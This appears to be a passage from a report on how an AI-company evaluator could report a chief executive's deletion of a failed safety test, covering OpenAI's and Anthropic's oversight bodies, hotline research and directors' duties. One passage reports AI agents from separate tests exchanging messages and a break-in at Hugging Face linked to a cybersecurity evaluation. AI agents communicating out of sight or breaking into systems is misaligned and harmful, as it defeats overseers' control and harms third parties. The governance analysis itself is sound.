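This secrecy is hard on a falsely accused chief executive, who has a strong claim to hear and answer the accusation. Barclays' investigators eventually found the allegations in both letters unsubstantiated, and Staley said he had been trying to protect a colleague from an unfair attack.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), its whistleblower law, entitles people accused in a report to be presumed innocent, to see their file and to answer the accusation. ISO also includes a section on protecting the subjects of a report. These protections don't require a company to reveal who made the accusation. Under the directive, a company can disclose the reporter's identity, or any detail from which someone could work it out, only with the reporter's consent or where the law requires it for an official investigation or court proceedings. Without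 that consent, a company can't disclose this information just to help the accused respond to an internal inquiry.

The directive's articles don't specify when to tell the accused. The ISO guide to investigations recommends keeping top management "reasonably informed" under an agreed plan or as the investigators think necessary, which leaves some of the timing to the investigators.

Telling the chief executive at once could settle the matter quickly if there is an innocent explanation. But if the accusation is true, it gives the chief executive time to delete the earlier draft and look for the author. The European Union's directive lets a reporter go public and keep their protection if they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority is unlikely to work, for instance because someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

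In the evaluator's case, the directors should copy the evidence first and tell the chief executive soon afterwards. Copying the test records, both drafts and the relevant messages might take a day or two, and an innocent chief executive loses little by waiting that long. The directors should tell the chief executive at about the time they start interviewing, because the six colleagues will talk and the investigation probably won't stay secret past the second interview. In any case, they should do so before they reach a finding. If the launch is only days away, they may have to move faster and accept that they have copied less. Boards that routinely ask for original test results before every launch can request them without revealing an investigation.

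The chief executive needs to know the substance of the accusation but doesn't need to read the report. Once the directors have both drafts, they can ask who removed the failed test and why, and the chief executive can answer fully without knowing who first raised it. This is fairer than asking anyone to rebut an anonymous witness, and it reveals less about the evaluator. It works less well when the accusation rests on a private conversation, because any description specific enough to answer would identify the other participant. The directors may then have to ask the reporter, through the hotline, for permission to describe the conversation, and drop that part of the case if the reporter refuses.

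At the same meeting, the directors should tell the chief executive in writing not to look for the author, delete anything, or discuss the matter with staff. For some months, any dismissal, transfer or pay cut on the safety teams should also require the directors' approval. If this rule covered only the six people who knew about the test, it would give the chief executive a list of suspects.

If the accusation turns out to be wrong, the chief executive and everyone else who knew about the case should get that finding in writing. The evaluator should stay anonymous even then. The directive provides for penalties against people who knowingly report false information, but an evaluator who saw a real deletion and misunderstood the reason for it hasn't lied.

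## Safety committees and trusts as recipients

OpenAI and Anthropic each have an oversight body that excludes the chief executive. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect directors. An evaluator who distrusts the compliance department might reasonably consider writing to one of them about the deleted test.

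Stopping a launch, replacing directors and dismissing a chief executive are separate powers, and none of these bodies holds all three directly.

| Body | Stop a launch | Choose directors | Dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI Foundation board | Through the committee | All of the company's directors | Through the company's directors |
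| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No published power | A majority of the directors | Through the directors it elects |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the first version of the committee in 2024, with Altman as a member and the power only to make recommendations. That September, OpenAI replaced it with a committee of outside directors that could supervise safety tests and delay launches (Fortune, 2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left. Because the Foundation is a nonprofit without shareholders, its own directors,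 including Altman, choose who sits on the board and its committees.

The committee's powers now rest partly on agreements with two states. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) that the Foundation controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, reviewed the change and agreed not to object on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It also required a contract giving the committee the right to approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security. On those questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter told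 Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

These powers suit the evaluator's case because the committee could hold back the model while it investigated the failed test, without first proving that the result crossed a threshold or that anyone had deliberately deleted it.

The committee has used its power over launches. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. A September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor the restructuring, cites the testimony and adds that the public doesn't know when or why the committee requested the delays. When the restructuring went through, the critic Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory"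 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The two formal requests are some evidence against his view, at least for launches.

The limits of the committee's authority are less clear because they depend on a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote its report. OpenAI had also not disclosed the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The term surely covers a launch with a missing test result, but it might not cover a chief executive's secret use of a model against a senator. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty to consider only the mission did not explicitly extend to decisions such as lobbying.

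### What the committee can find out

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the company regularly gives its directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety and security. This right is generous in ordinary circumstances, but it only entitles him to see what the directors see. The evaluator's complaint is that someone removed a test from the directors' briefing, so Kolter would receive the same shortened briefing.

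A more helpful condition requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask to speak to the people who ran the failed test, but the condition doesn't give employees a way to contact the Foundation.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. Without its own staff, the committee would have to ask the company's employees to find the test records, interpret them and search for earlier drafts.

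The break-in at Hugging Face in July raised doubts about how much the committee hears. OpenAI staff had noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages as early as May. On 27 June, staff handling the problem linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these problems. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in, which is a sensible role, but the members needed to know about the earlier problems in June, before the break-in happened.

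If the evaluator uses OpenAI's Integrity Line, the report needs an executive's cooperation to reach the committee, because Compliance decides whether to pass it on. The evaluator could instead write to Kolter directly, but Kolter would then need an executive's cooperation to get the original result. OpenAI's published policy also doesn't explain how to contact him.

Kolter could decline to finish the final review until he had every original result for the model. He has asked for more data before other launches, so the request needn't reveal that anyone had complained. The company might still send an incomplete set. Kolter would then have to ask for the missing test by name, which would narrow the possible sources to perhaps a dozen people. He could still refuse to approve the launch if his colleagues agreed, and he wouldn't need Altman's agreement.

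### The OpenAI Foundation board

The committee cannot remove the person who ordered the deletion. The Foundation's board has more power, since it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive.

The two boards consist mostly of the same people. In June, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July, and Christiano joined the Foundation's in September. If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom are also directors of the company. Even if Kolter and Christiano both voted to replace the company's board, they would need four of its members to vote with them for a majority of six.

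Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over the company's board means little. In the evaluator's case, directors who approved the launch after reading the shortened briefing would also have to admit that they had missed something, and then decide, as Foundation directors, whether they had done their job at the company. But the overlap could save time, because directors convinced that Altman had misled them could meet as the company's board and dismiss him themselves, without first replacing any of its members.

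Both states wanted some separation between the boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. Christiano meets that condition, since the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer there. California instead asks for "at least one current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. Either way, the existing directors kept both of their roles when he was appointed.

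California's agreement also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the board decide who has a compromising interest. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain raises as a conflict. A director with a customer relationship can still read a test result honestly, but the relationship is a reason to prefer Kolter or Christiano as the first recipient. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at 26% when the restructuring closed, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Delaying an important model could cost the Foundation a great deal of money, even though the directors aren't allowed to consider the company's shareholders when they decide on safety.

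The Foundation can remove the company's directors, and so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote. A director who backed the evaluator would therefore have some reason to worry about shareholders, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three people on a board of nine.

To keep the report from Altman, the evaluator could write only to Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. As with Kolter, Taylor would first depend on an executive when he tried to get the original result. He would be in a stronger position than an observer, because he could call a meeting of the company's board and have it order the chief executive to hand over the result. Someone at the company would still have to carry out the order.

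The agreements also leave the evaluator with a recipient outside OpenAI, California's Attorney General, who can go to court in San Francisco over a dispute about the agreement and must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Senior company staff meet the Attorney General's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee are available to meet it twice a year. An evaluator at OpenAI who uses SB 53's route to the Attorney General can therefore reach an office with direct legal leverage over the Foundation without relying on any executive. However, the office would eventually need the company's records too.

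### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five seats, four of them filled when the company filed for its share offering in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security
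- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, they lose no money if a launch is delayed. They are weaker on technical questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with these backgrounds could recognise a misleading briefing but would need help judging whether the deleted test was sound.

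The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no vote on most other questions that go to shareholders, and it can't remove the directors it didn't elect, who include Dario Amodei. To remove a chief executive, it would have to rely on the directors it elected to outvote the others.

In early October the trust was one director short of that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats, four of which were the trust's to fill. The trust had filled three, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had left the fourth empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break a three-to-three tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he plainly would if he were the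 one accused. But a motion to dismiss him would still fail on a tied vote, so the trust's three directors would need either one more vote or his absence. Filling the empty seat would have been the simplest way for the trust to strengthen its position.

Nor should the evaluator simply write to the chair of Anthropic's board. The filing names Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, as chairperson.

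### What the trustees would learn

Anthropic says the trust advises the board and leadership on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. The trustees need some knowledge of the company's models to give this advice, but they may get most of it from the leaders they advise. The company must also notify the trust before certain major actions. The examples in loops are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Such notices would not cover an ordinary launch or reveal a test that someone had removed from a briefing.

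Anthropic's published routes for staff reports do not include the trust. They lead to the Responsible Scaling Officer, other senior leaders and, later, the directors. The evaluator's report would therefore reach the trustees only if a senior leader decided to forward it.

An evaluator could avoid this by writing to Shah or Fontaine at their own organisations, but that carries a legal risk. Trustees aren't a public authority, and it's unclear whether they have authority over an Anthropic employee, so SB 53 may not protect the report. Anthropic could also argue that the evaluator had disclosed confidential information to outsiders. Anthropic could remove most of this risk with very little effort by publishing a short rule that names the trust as an authorised recipient.

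Even if the report reaches the trustees and they believe it, they have no published right to search the company's records or stop the launch. They would do best to forward the report to one of the directors they elected, who can demand the records as a board member. The evaluator would have done better to write to that director directly. The trust becomes more useful if the directors ignore the report, because it can replace the ones it elected. But the trustees would need to find and brief willing candidates, and the model could be on sale by then.

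### Whether shareholders can overrule the trust

Critics have argued that Anthropic's trust may be powerless. They point out that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms the company hadn't published, and that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders opposed.

The case for letting stockholders overrule the trust appears in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It describes three ways to amend the arrangement:

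1. The trustees and the stockholders both agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree, but only before the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

The article calls the supermajority override "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions, and presents the whole trust as a modest experiment. The required supermajority grows over time, as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. The need for a failsafe is a fair reason to have an override, since trustees who answer to nobody could also do harm. But it doesn't address the critics' main complaint, since they wanted to know how large the supermajority was and who could assemble it.

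In the version of Anthropic's charter that loops examined, shareholders could not convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. Any power to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in its separate agreement, which was private. On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal still described the trust's rules as undisclosed, in an article that Bilanz ran in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The article also reported that the trust can block major decisions, though the published terms suggest that the trust would have to do so through its directors.

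The filing four days later settled part of the argument by confirming that the trust has the formal power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's special share has no expiry date. Anthropic completed the share offering in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), so investors have bought shares on those terms.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as keeping the override in another form, because the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders hold a controlling vote on most shareholder matters, while other employees receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters. Large partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes, so the older worry that commercial investors would override a cautious trust is less pressing.

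The new arrangement poses a different problem for a report about the chief executive, because Dario Amodei is one of the founders and so belongs to the group that could overrule the trustees. He would need most of his co-founders and the employees as well. Some of those employees would be the evaluator's colleagues, and many might refuse if they knew that the chief executive had hidden a failed test from the directors. But if the directors had kept the investigation secret, as they should in its early stages, the employees might hear only his side before they voted.

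### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The best-known safety councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft are management bodies. Google DeepMind's chief operating officer has co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Microsoft's president and chief technology officer have led its Responsible AI Council. Either council could correct a product team that skipped a test, but a report about the chief executive would be in an executive's hands as soon as it arrived. Meta's Oversight Board is more independent, but it reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms and has no comparable role in launching AI models. An evaluator at any of the three companies would do better to write to the listed company's audit committee, which includes no executives.

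## What research shows about hotline reports on senior executives

There is fairly good research on whether employees' hotline tips expose wrongdoing, but little on what happens when a tip accuses a senior executive. Most reports concern ordinary staff and managers because there are far more of them. The research can still help the evaluator judge whether the hotline is worth using, and help directors judge how far to trust the hotline's figures.

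### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* draws on a survey of fraud investigators that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners runs every two years. Each respondent described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, yielding 2,402 usable cases. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers, vendors and anonymous sources.

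Dyck, Morse and Zingales had reached a similar result in 2010. According to the summary in Soltes's *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), they found that employees detect and report misconduct more often than auditors, analysts or the media do. Employees probably matter even more when the misconduct concerns safety. An auditor may notice missing money, but deleting a failed test from a briefing doesn't change the accounts. Such a deletion wouldn't appear in ACFE's data either, since ACFE counts only frauds in which someone enriched themselves by misusing their employer's resources.

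Frauds in the ACFE survey caused a median loss of $100,000 over 11 months at companies with a formal reporting channel, compared with $150,000 over 17 months at companies without one. Some of that difference may come from better auditors and tighter controls at the companies that set up a channel.

Many people who report a fraud don't use the formal channel. When they told someone inside the company instead, they most often chose their direct supervisor (32%). Telling a supervisor works well enough for a false expense claim, but the evaluator's supervisor ultimately works for the chief executive. Management also hears about frauds more often than directors do. After someone discovered a fraud, management learned of it in 64% of cases, the board in 25% and an independent audit committee in 13%, so directors learned of at most 38%, though many of the frauds were too small to need a board's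 attention.

### Sending test reports to hotlines

Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, tested corporate hotlines by sending them inquiries. He drew a random sample of 250 companies from 685 large and mid-sized American listed companies, and sent nearly all of them four inquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. He used web forms where he could and email otherwise, spread the inquiries over two months in random order, and returned about two weeks after each one to read the reply. Each inquiry asked for guidance about something that might be about to happen, which gave the company a reason to answer and reduced the legal risk of making false reports.

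A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) recounts a case from the published version of the study, Soltes's *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), in which the person who answered the phone didn't know it was the hotline. When inquiries got through, more than 90% of companies replied in reasonable time. Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate when they say companies routinely ignore their hotlines.

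He also found that 13% of the companies discouraged anonymity, usually by urging people to give their names. Those companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations or features that predict weak internal controls. Some companies with predicted weaknesses told him it was acceptable to go ahead with the possible bribe, without asking for more information.

The results probably overstate how well hotlines work in general, as Soltes acknowledges, because large companies are more likely to have a compliance department. A company may also reply to a report without investigating it. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, where staff received more than seven calls about the same theft over two years and failed to investigate them. He varied the subject of his inquiries but not the rank of the person they concerned, so a company that answered him promptly about harassment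 might have handled an accusation against its chief executive differently.

A board could test its own hotline by having an outside lawyer submit a fictional report accusing the chief executive. The lawyer would tell only the chair of the audit committee, and would record who opens the report and how long it takes to reach a director. If the routing fails, the chief executive will read a false accusation and the chair will have to explain the test. That would be embarrassing, but much less harmful than discovering the fault with a real report.

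### Busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits

A working hotline is only useful if the company acts on the reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch looked for signs that companies do this in the records of NAVEX, the largest hotline vendor, and described their results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Their data covered more than 900 listed companies but included limited information on each report, without names or text. They measured how actively each company used its hotline, partly by the number of reports from employees, and compared this with the lawsuits it later faced.

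Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports faced fewer lawsuits, although one might expect more reports to indicate more problems. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use (roughly, the typical gap between a company and the average) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements in the following year. Over three years the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. A later version of the study also linked heavier use to fewer government fines, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. Welch (2020), in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, adds that companies with active hotlines had 46% fewer negative news stories.

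Stubben and Welch argue that every company has problems, and that reports let management fix them before anyone sues. This is plausible, but companies weren't randomly assigned busy or quiet hotlines, so something else could explain why those with more reports face fewer lawsuits. In their data, companies with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less, and more profitable companies used them more. A well-run company might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, such as treating its staff decently. A chief executive who frightens people could cause both few reports and many lawsuits, in which case advertising the hotline more widely wouldn't help much. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between companies, but fear of the chief executive is hard to measure.

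Even if heavily used hotlines prevent lawsuits, the benefit may not extend to reports about the chief executive. In Stubben and Welch's explanation, hotlines work because management learns of a problem and wants to fix it, but a chief executive who ordered the deletion of a failed test already knows about it.

The study gives directors a reason not to be reassured by few hotline reports. If a chief executive tells the board that staff have filed only three reports all year, that may mean staff are content or that they are too afraid to use the hotline.

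### How many reports investigators confirm

The most recent large set of figures is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and customised versions of these comparisons, so it has an interest in presenting hotlines as useful. The dataset includes only organisations that received at least ten reports during the year. This tends to exclude organisations whose hotlines are little-used or deeply distrusted, so the hotlines in the dataset look healthier than hotlines in general.

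| Measure | Median organisation, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | 55% |
| Substantiation rate, all reports | 44% |
| Substantiation rate, named reports | 50% |
| Substantiation rate, anonymous reports | 34% |
| Days to close a case | 28 |

At the median rate, an AI company with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year, more than half of them anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, found almost the same share of anonymous reports, 56%.

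The difference between named and anonymous reports matters because the evaluator will almost certainly report anonymously. Anonymous reports may be weaker on average because people who make things up prefer not to sign their names. Investigators also find it harder to question anonymous reporters. At the median organisation, the reporter returned to the system even once in only 31% of anonymous cases. An evaluator who keeps logging in to answer questions therefore has a better chance than 34%, although NAVEX doesn't publish a separate rate for such reporters. Organisations with between 2,500 and 9,999 employees, which would include the AI company above, had the lowest substantiation rates and the highest shares of anonymous reports.

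The time to close a case rose by a week from 2024. Complicated subjects take longer, with a median of 40 days for accounting complaints and 68 for bribery and corruption. The real times may be longer, because some organisations mark a case as closed when they refer it to another department, which continues investigating. Even 28 days would be too long if the model in the evaluator's report launches in three weeks.

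### Two explanations for a low substantiation rate

If a company confirms only 27% of its reports, staff may be complaining too much, or its investigators may be bad at their jobs or afraid to do them.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports investigated | 100 | 100 |
| Reports that are true | 30 | 75 |
| Share of true reports that investigators confirm | 90% | 36% |
| Reports confirmed | 27 | 27 |
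| True reports that investigators fail to confirm | 3 | 48 |

Both companies substantiate 27% of hotline reports. Company A has good investigators but receives many mistaken reports, so it might explain to staff what the hotline is for. Company B's staff are usually right, but its investigators miss most of the misconduct that staff report. If Company B's directors responded by discouraging weak reports, they would make things worse.

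The directors could tell the two companies apart by having an outside lawyer re-examine 20 of the 73 unconfirmed cases, chosen at random. The lawyer would expect to find about one true report among the 20 at Company A and about 13 at Company B. In real reviews, evidence disappears and some cases remain uncertain, but the difference is large enough to show up in a small, imperfect sample.

A high substantiation rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because a company can raise it by leaving out difficult cases. NAVEX calculates the rate from reports that investigators found to be correct, partly correct or inaccurate, and excludes those they closed for "insufficient information". A company that receives 100 reports, closes 40 for lack of information and confirms 24 of the other 60 has a rate of 40%, although it confirmed only 24% of all the reports. Directors couldn't tell from the rate if every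 accusation against the chief executive were among the 40. They should therefore ask for the number of cases in each category, and read every file on the chief executive that was closed for lack of information.

Under NAVEX's definitions, a gatekeeper who gives up on a case because the evaluator stopped replying should record it as "insufficient information", not "unsubstantiated". The middle half of NAVEX's customers have substantiation rates between 28% and 62%, and some of that spread may come from how they label cases.

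### The missing rate for chief executives

Neither NAVEX's data nor ACFE's survey shows how often accusations against chief executives prove true. NAVEX breaks down its substantiation rate by subject, reporting channel, size of organisation and whether the reporter gave a name, but not by the rank of the accused. ACFE's survey includes only completed cases in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud, so it leaves out accusations that failed, rightly or wrongly.

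A single company would receive too few reports about its chief executive to calculate a useful rate. If one report in 500 accused the chief executive, which is only a guess, a company with 50 reports a year would receive one such report a decade. AI companies publish no outcome data, and even complete figures from all of them would include only a handful of cases. At the same guessed frequency, customers of the hotline vendor NAVEX would have received more than 4,700 such reports in 2025. A vendor that recorded the rank of the accused could publish a rate without identifying anyone.

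The closest evidence comes from Stubben and Welch, who found, according to Audit Analytics, that companies reviewed reports alleging management involvement more often than other kinds, such as human resources complaints. This is mildly encouraging, but "management" can mean a shop manager, and a company can review a report without confirming it.

Investigators may confirm a smaller share of reports about chief executives than about other employees. Accusers have more to fear from a chief executive, so they are more likely to stay anonymous, and investigators confirm anonymous reports less often. The investigators may also work for the accused, who controls much of the evidence. But someone with a vague grievance might report a colleague and hesitate to report the chief executive, so the accusations that do arrive could be stronger than average.

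Welch's research on secondhand reports somewhat supports this more hopeful view. In more than two million reports, companies were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a report from someone who had heard about the misconduct than from someone who had experienced or seen it. If they confirmed 30% of firsthand reports, for example, they would confirm about 44% of secondhand ones. Compliance officers whom Welch consulted weren't surprised. They said that people with secondhand information usually check it before reporting it, while firsthand reports are more often frivolous or personally motivated. They also said that many people with valid firsthand reports never make them because they fear retaliation.

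This matters for the evaluator's report, which may be partly secondhand. The evaluator saw the failed test and both drafts of the briefing, but may have heard from a colleague that the chief executive ordered the deletion. A director who dismissed that part as hearsay before speaking to the colleague would be acting too hastily.

NAVEX's rates by subject suggest which parts of the accusation an investigator could confirm. Across all of its customers' reports, investigators confirmed 74% of those about misuse of company assets and 73% of those about confidential information, but only 32% of discrimination complaints. Misused assets and leaked documents often leave records, while discrimination usually depends on someone's motives. The evaluator's report contains both kinds of claim. The two drafts can prove that a test was removed from the briefing, but the chief executive may have given the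 order only in conversation and may have told no one the reason.

An investigator could easily confirm the deletion but fail to establish who ordered it. NAVEX would count that report as substantiated because it is partly correct, even though the investigation established nothing about the chief executive. A published rate for reports on chief executives would need to separate cases that confirm only the event from those that also confirm the executive's role. The 34% figure comes largely from complaints about workplace behavior. Until someone publishes a rate for chief executives, directors shouldn't treat 34% as the probability that an anonymous accusation against theirs is true.

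### What happens to the culprit and the reporter

ACFE has better evidence on what happens once an investigator has identified the culprit. Its survey separates employees, managers, and a combined group of owners and executives:

| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
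| Dismissed | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Received no punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Executives steal more, which isn't surprising because they control more money. The extra 15 months it takes to detect them are more relevant to the evaluator. Executives may cause the delay by overriding controls that would catch an employee, and subordinates may add to it by keeping quiet about their suspicions. ACFE's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They also come from each examiner's largest case, so they describe big frauds better than typical ones.

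The dismissal rate may be lower partly because the group includes owners, and there may be nobody with the power to dismiss an owner. Some executives may also have resigned or settled before the company could fire them. But forced resignations and settlements don't explain why 12% of the group received no punishment, six times the share among employees, even though an investigator had identified them as the culprits. So even if the evaluator can prove the accusation, the chief executive may go unpunished.

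The evidence on retaliation is weaker. Investigators at NAVEX's customers confirmed only 16% of retaliation complaints in 2025, the lowest rate of any subject NAVEX tracks. Some reporters may blame an ordinary bad performance review on their report. Retaliation is also hard to prove, because a manager can nearly always give another reason for a transfer or a small bonus. And the company has an incentive not to confirm a complaint, because it may have to pay compensation if its own investigator finds against it. NAVEX warns boards that a low number of retaliation complaints does not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation.

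NAVEX's substantiation rate for these complaints doesn't distinguish between people who accused a supervisor and people who accused a chief executive, and ACFE's figures by rank cover how culprits were punished, not how reporters were treated. Accusing the chief executive is probably more dangerous, since nobody in management can overrule a chief executive who wants to get rid of someone. But a supervisor has more everyday opportunities to retaliate, and the chief executive of a large company may never have met the accuser.

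Retaliation against anonymous reporters is especially hard to count. An evaluator who loses a project after reporting anonymously can't easily ask the company to reverse the decision without admitting to having written the report. A year after the report, directors could check for changes in the pay, roles and employment of everyone on the teams that knew about the test. If several of them had left or lost responsibilities while similar teams stayed intact, the directors would have reason to investigate, even without knowing who the reporter was.

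## How directors judge an accusation against the person who informs them

Suppose the evaluator's unsigned, one-page report about a deleted test reaches two independent directors ten days before the launch. Their briefing doesn't mention the test. Nearly everything else they know about the model came from the chief executive or people the chief executive can dismiss.

### Where directors' information comes from

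Directors learn about their company from the papers management sends before a meeting, executives' briefings at the meeting, and board committees' reports. The committees usually rely on management's papers and briefings too, so their reports are less independent than they look. If someone removes a test from the papers, all three sources will omit it, and a director may wrongly conclude that they independently agree.

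The directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had this problem before an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that contaminates food, killed three people. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on a shareholder's lawsuit, recounts what the shareholder alleged from the board's minutes. Blue Bell had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. An executive told the directors in April that year about "a good report" from the state's environmental regulator, and told them in September that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. Both statements may have been true. The minutes first mention the contamination in February 2015, two days after the company began recalling products.

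A Blue Bell director would have understood a positive listeria test, but whether an AI model has failed a safety test can depend on which version staff tested, how hard they tried to draw out a dangerous ability, and where they set the pass mark. If the chief executive replies that the evaluator used an old version and a faulty scoring method, a director who spends a few days a month on the company can't tell whether the objection is valid. An expert such as Zico Kolter could, but only with the version number, the instructions given to the model and its original answers, all of which the company holds.

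### Why a stricter board may hear less

A tougher board might seem the obvious answer, but toughness can cost directors information. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors them. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The chief executive knows something the directors don't, and would get better advice by telling them.
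2. Directors who know more can also monitor more closely, and may overrule the chief executive.
3. An independent board monitors harder, so the chief executive risks more by telling it.
4. If the risk outweighs the value of the advice, the chief executive keeps quiet.
5. Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board, which intervenes less but learns more.

As an invented example, suppose the chief executive gains 2 points from the board's advice and loses 10 if overruled. A friendly board that knew everything would overrule the chief executive 10% of the time. That is an expected loss of 1 point, less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive talks. A strict board would overrule 40% of the time, an expected loss of 4 points, so the chief executive says nothing and the board doesn't know there is a decision to overrule.

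This is a good argument against treating every briefing as a cross-examination, but it is weak support for friendly boards in the evaluator's case. A chief executive who has hidden a failed test doesn't want advice about it, so even the friendly board's 10% is reason enough to keep quiet.

In this numerical example, the chief executive is also the directors' only source. If staff or records will probably reveal the test anyway, the chief executive gains little by hiding it and risks being caught. A working reporting channel for staff could therefore make the chief executive more forthcoming.

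Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with dual systems, which have a separate supervisory board. Separating advice from monitoring should ease the conflict between the two roles, provided the advisers don't tell the monitors everything they hear. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is only a partial example because most of its members also sit on the company's board.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

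Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, board committees, and outside experts whom the company or board chose with reasonable care, as well as on officers. Skadden (2014), a law firm that advises boards, defends the rule by arguing that people agree to be directors because they expect to be protected if they make a conscientious effort.

*Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2020) describes the statute's protection for directors as limited to reasonable reliance in good faith. Directors who ask the chief executive about the deleted test, hear a denial and stop there would struggle to call their reliance reasonable, since they knew the chief executive was the accused. Directors who read the original test record or hire their own expert get the same statutory protection as those who listen to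 management, so the law gives them no reason to prefer the chief executive's account.

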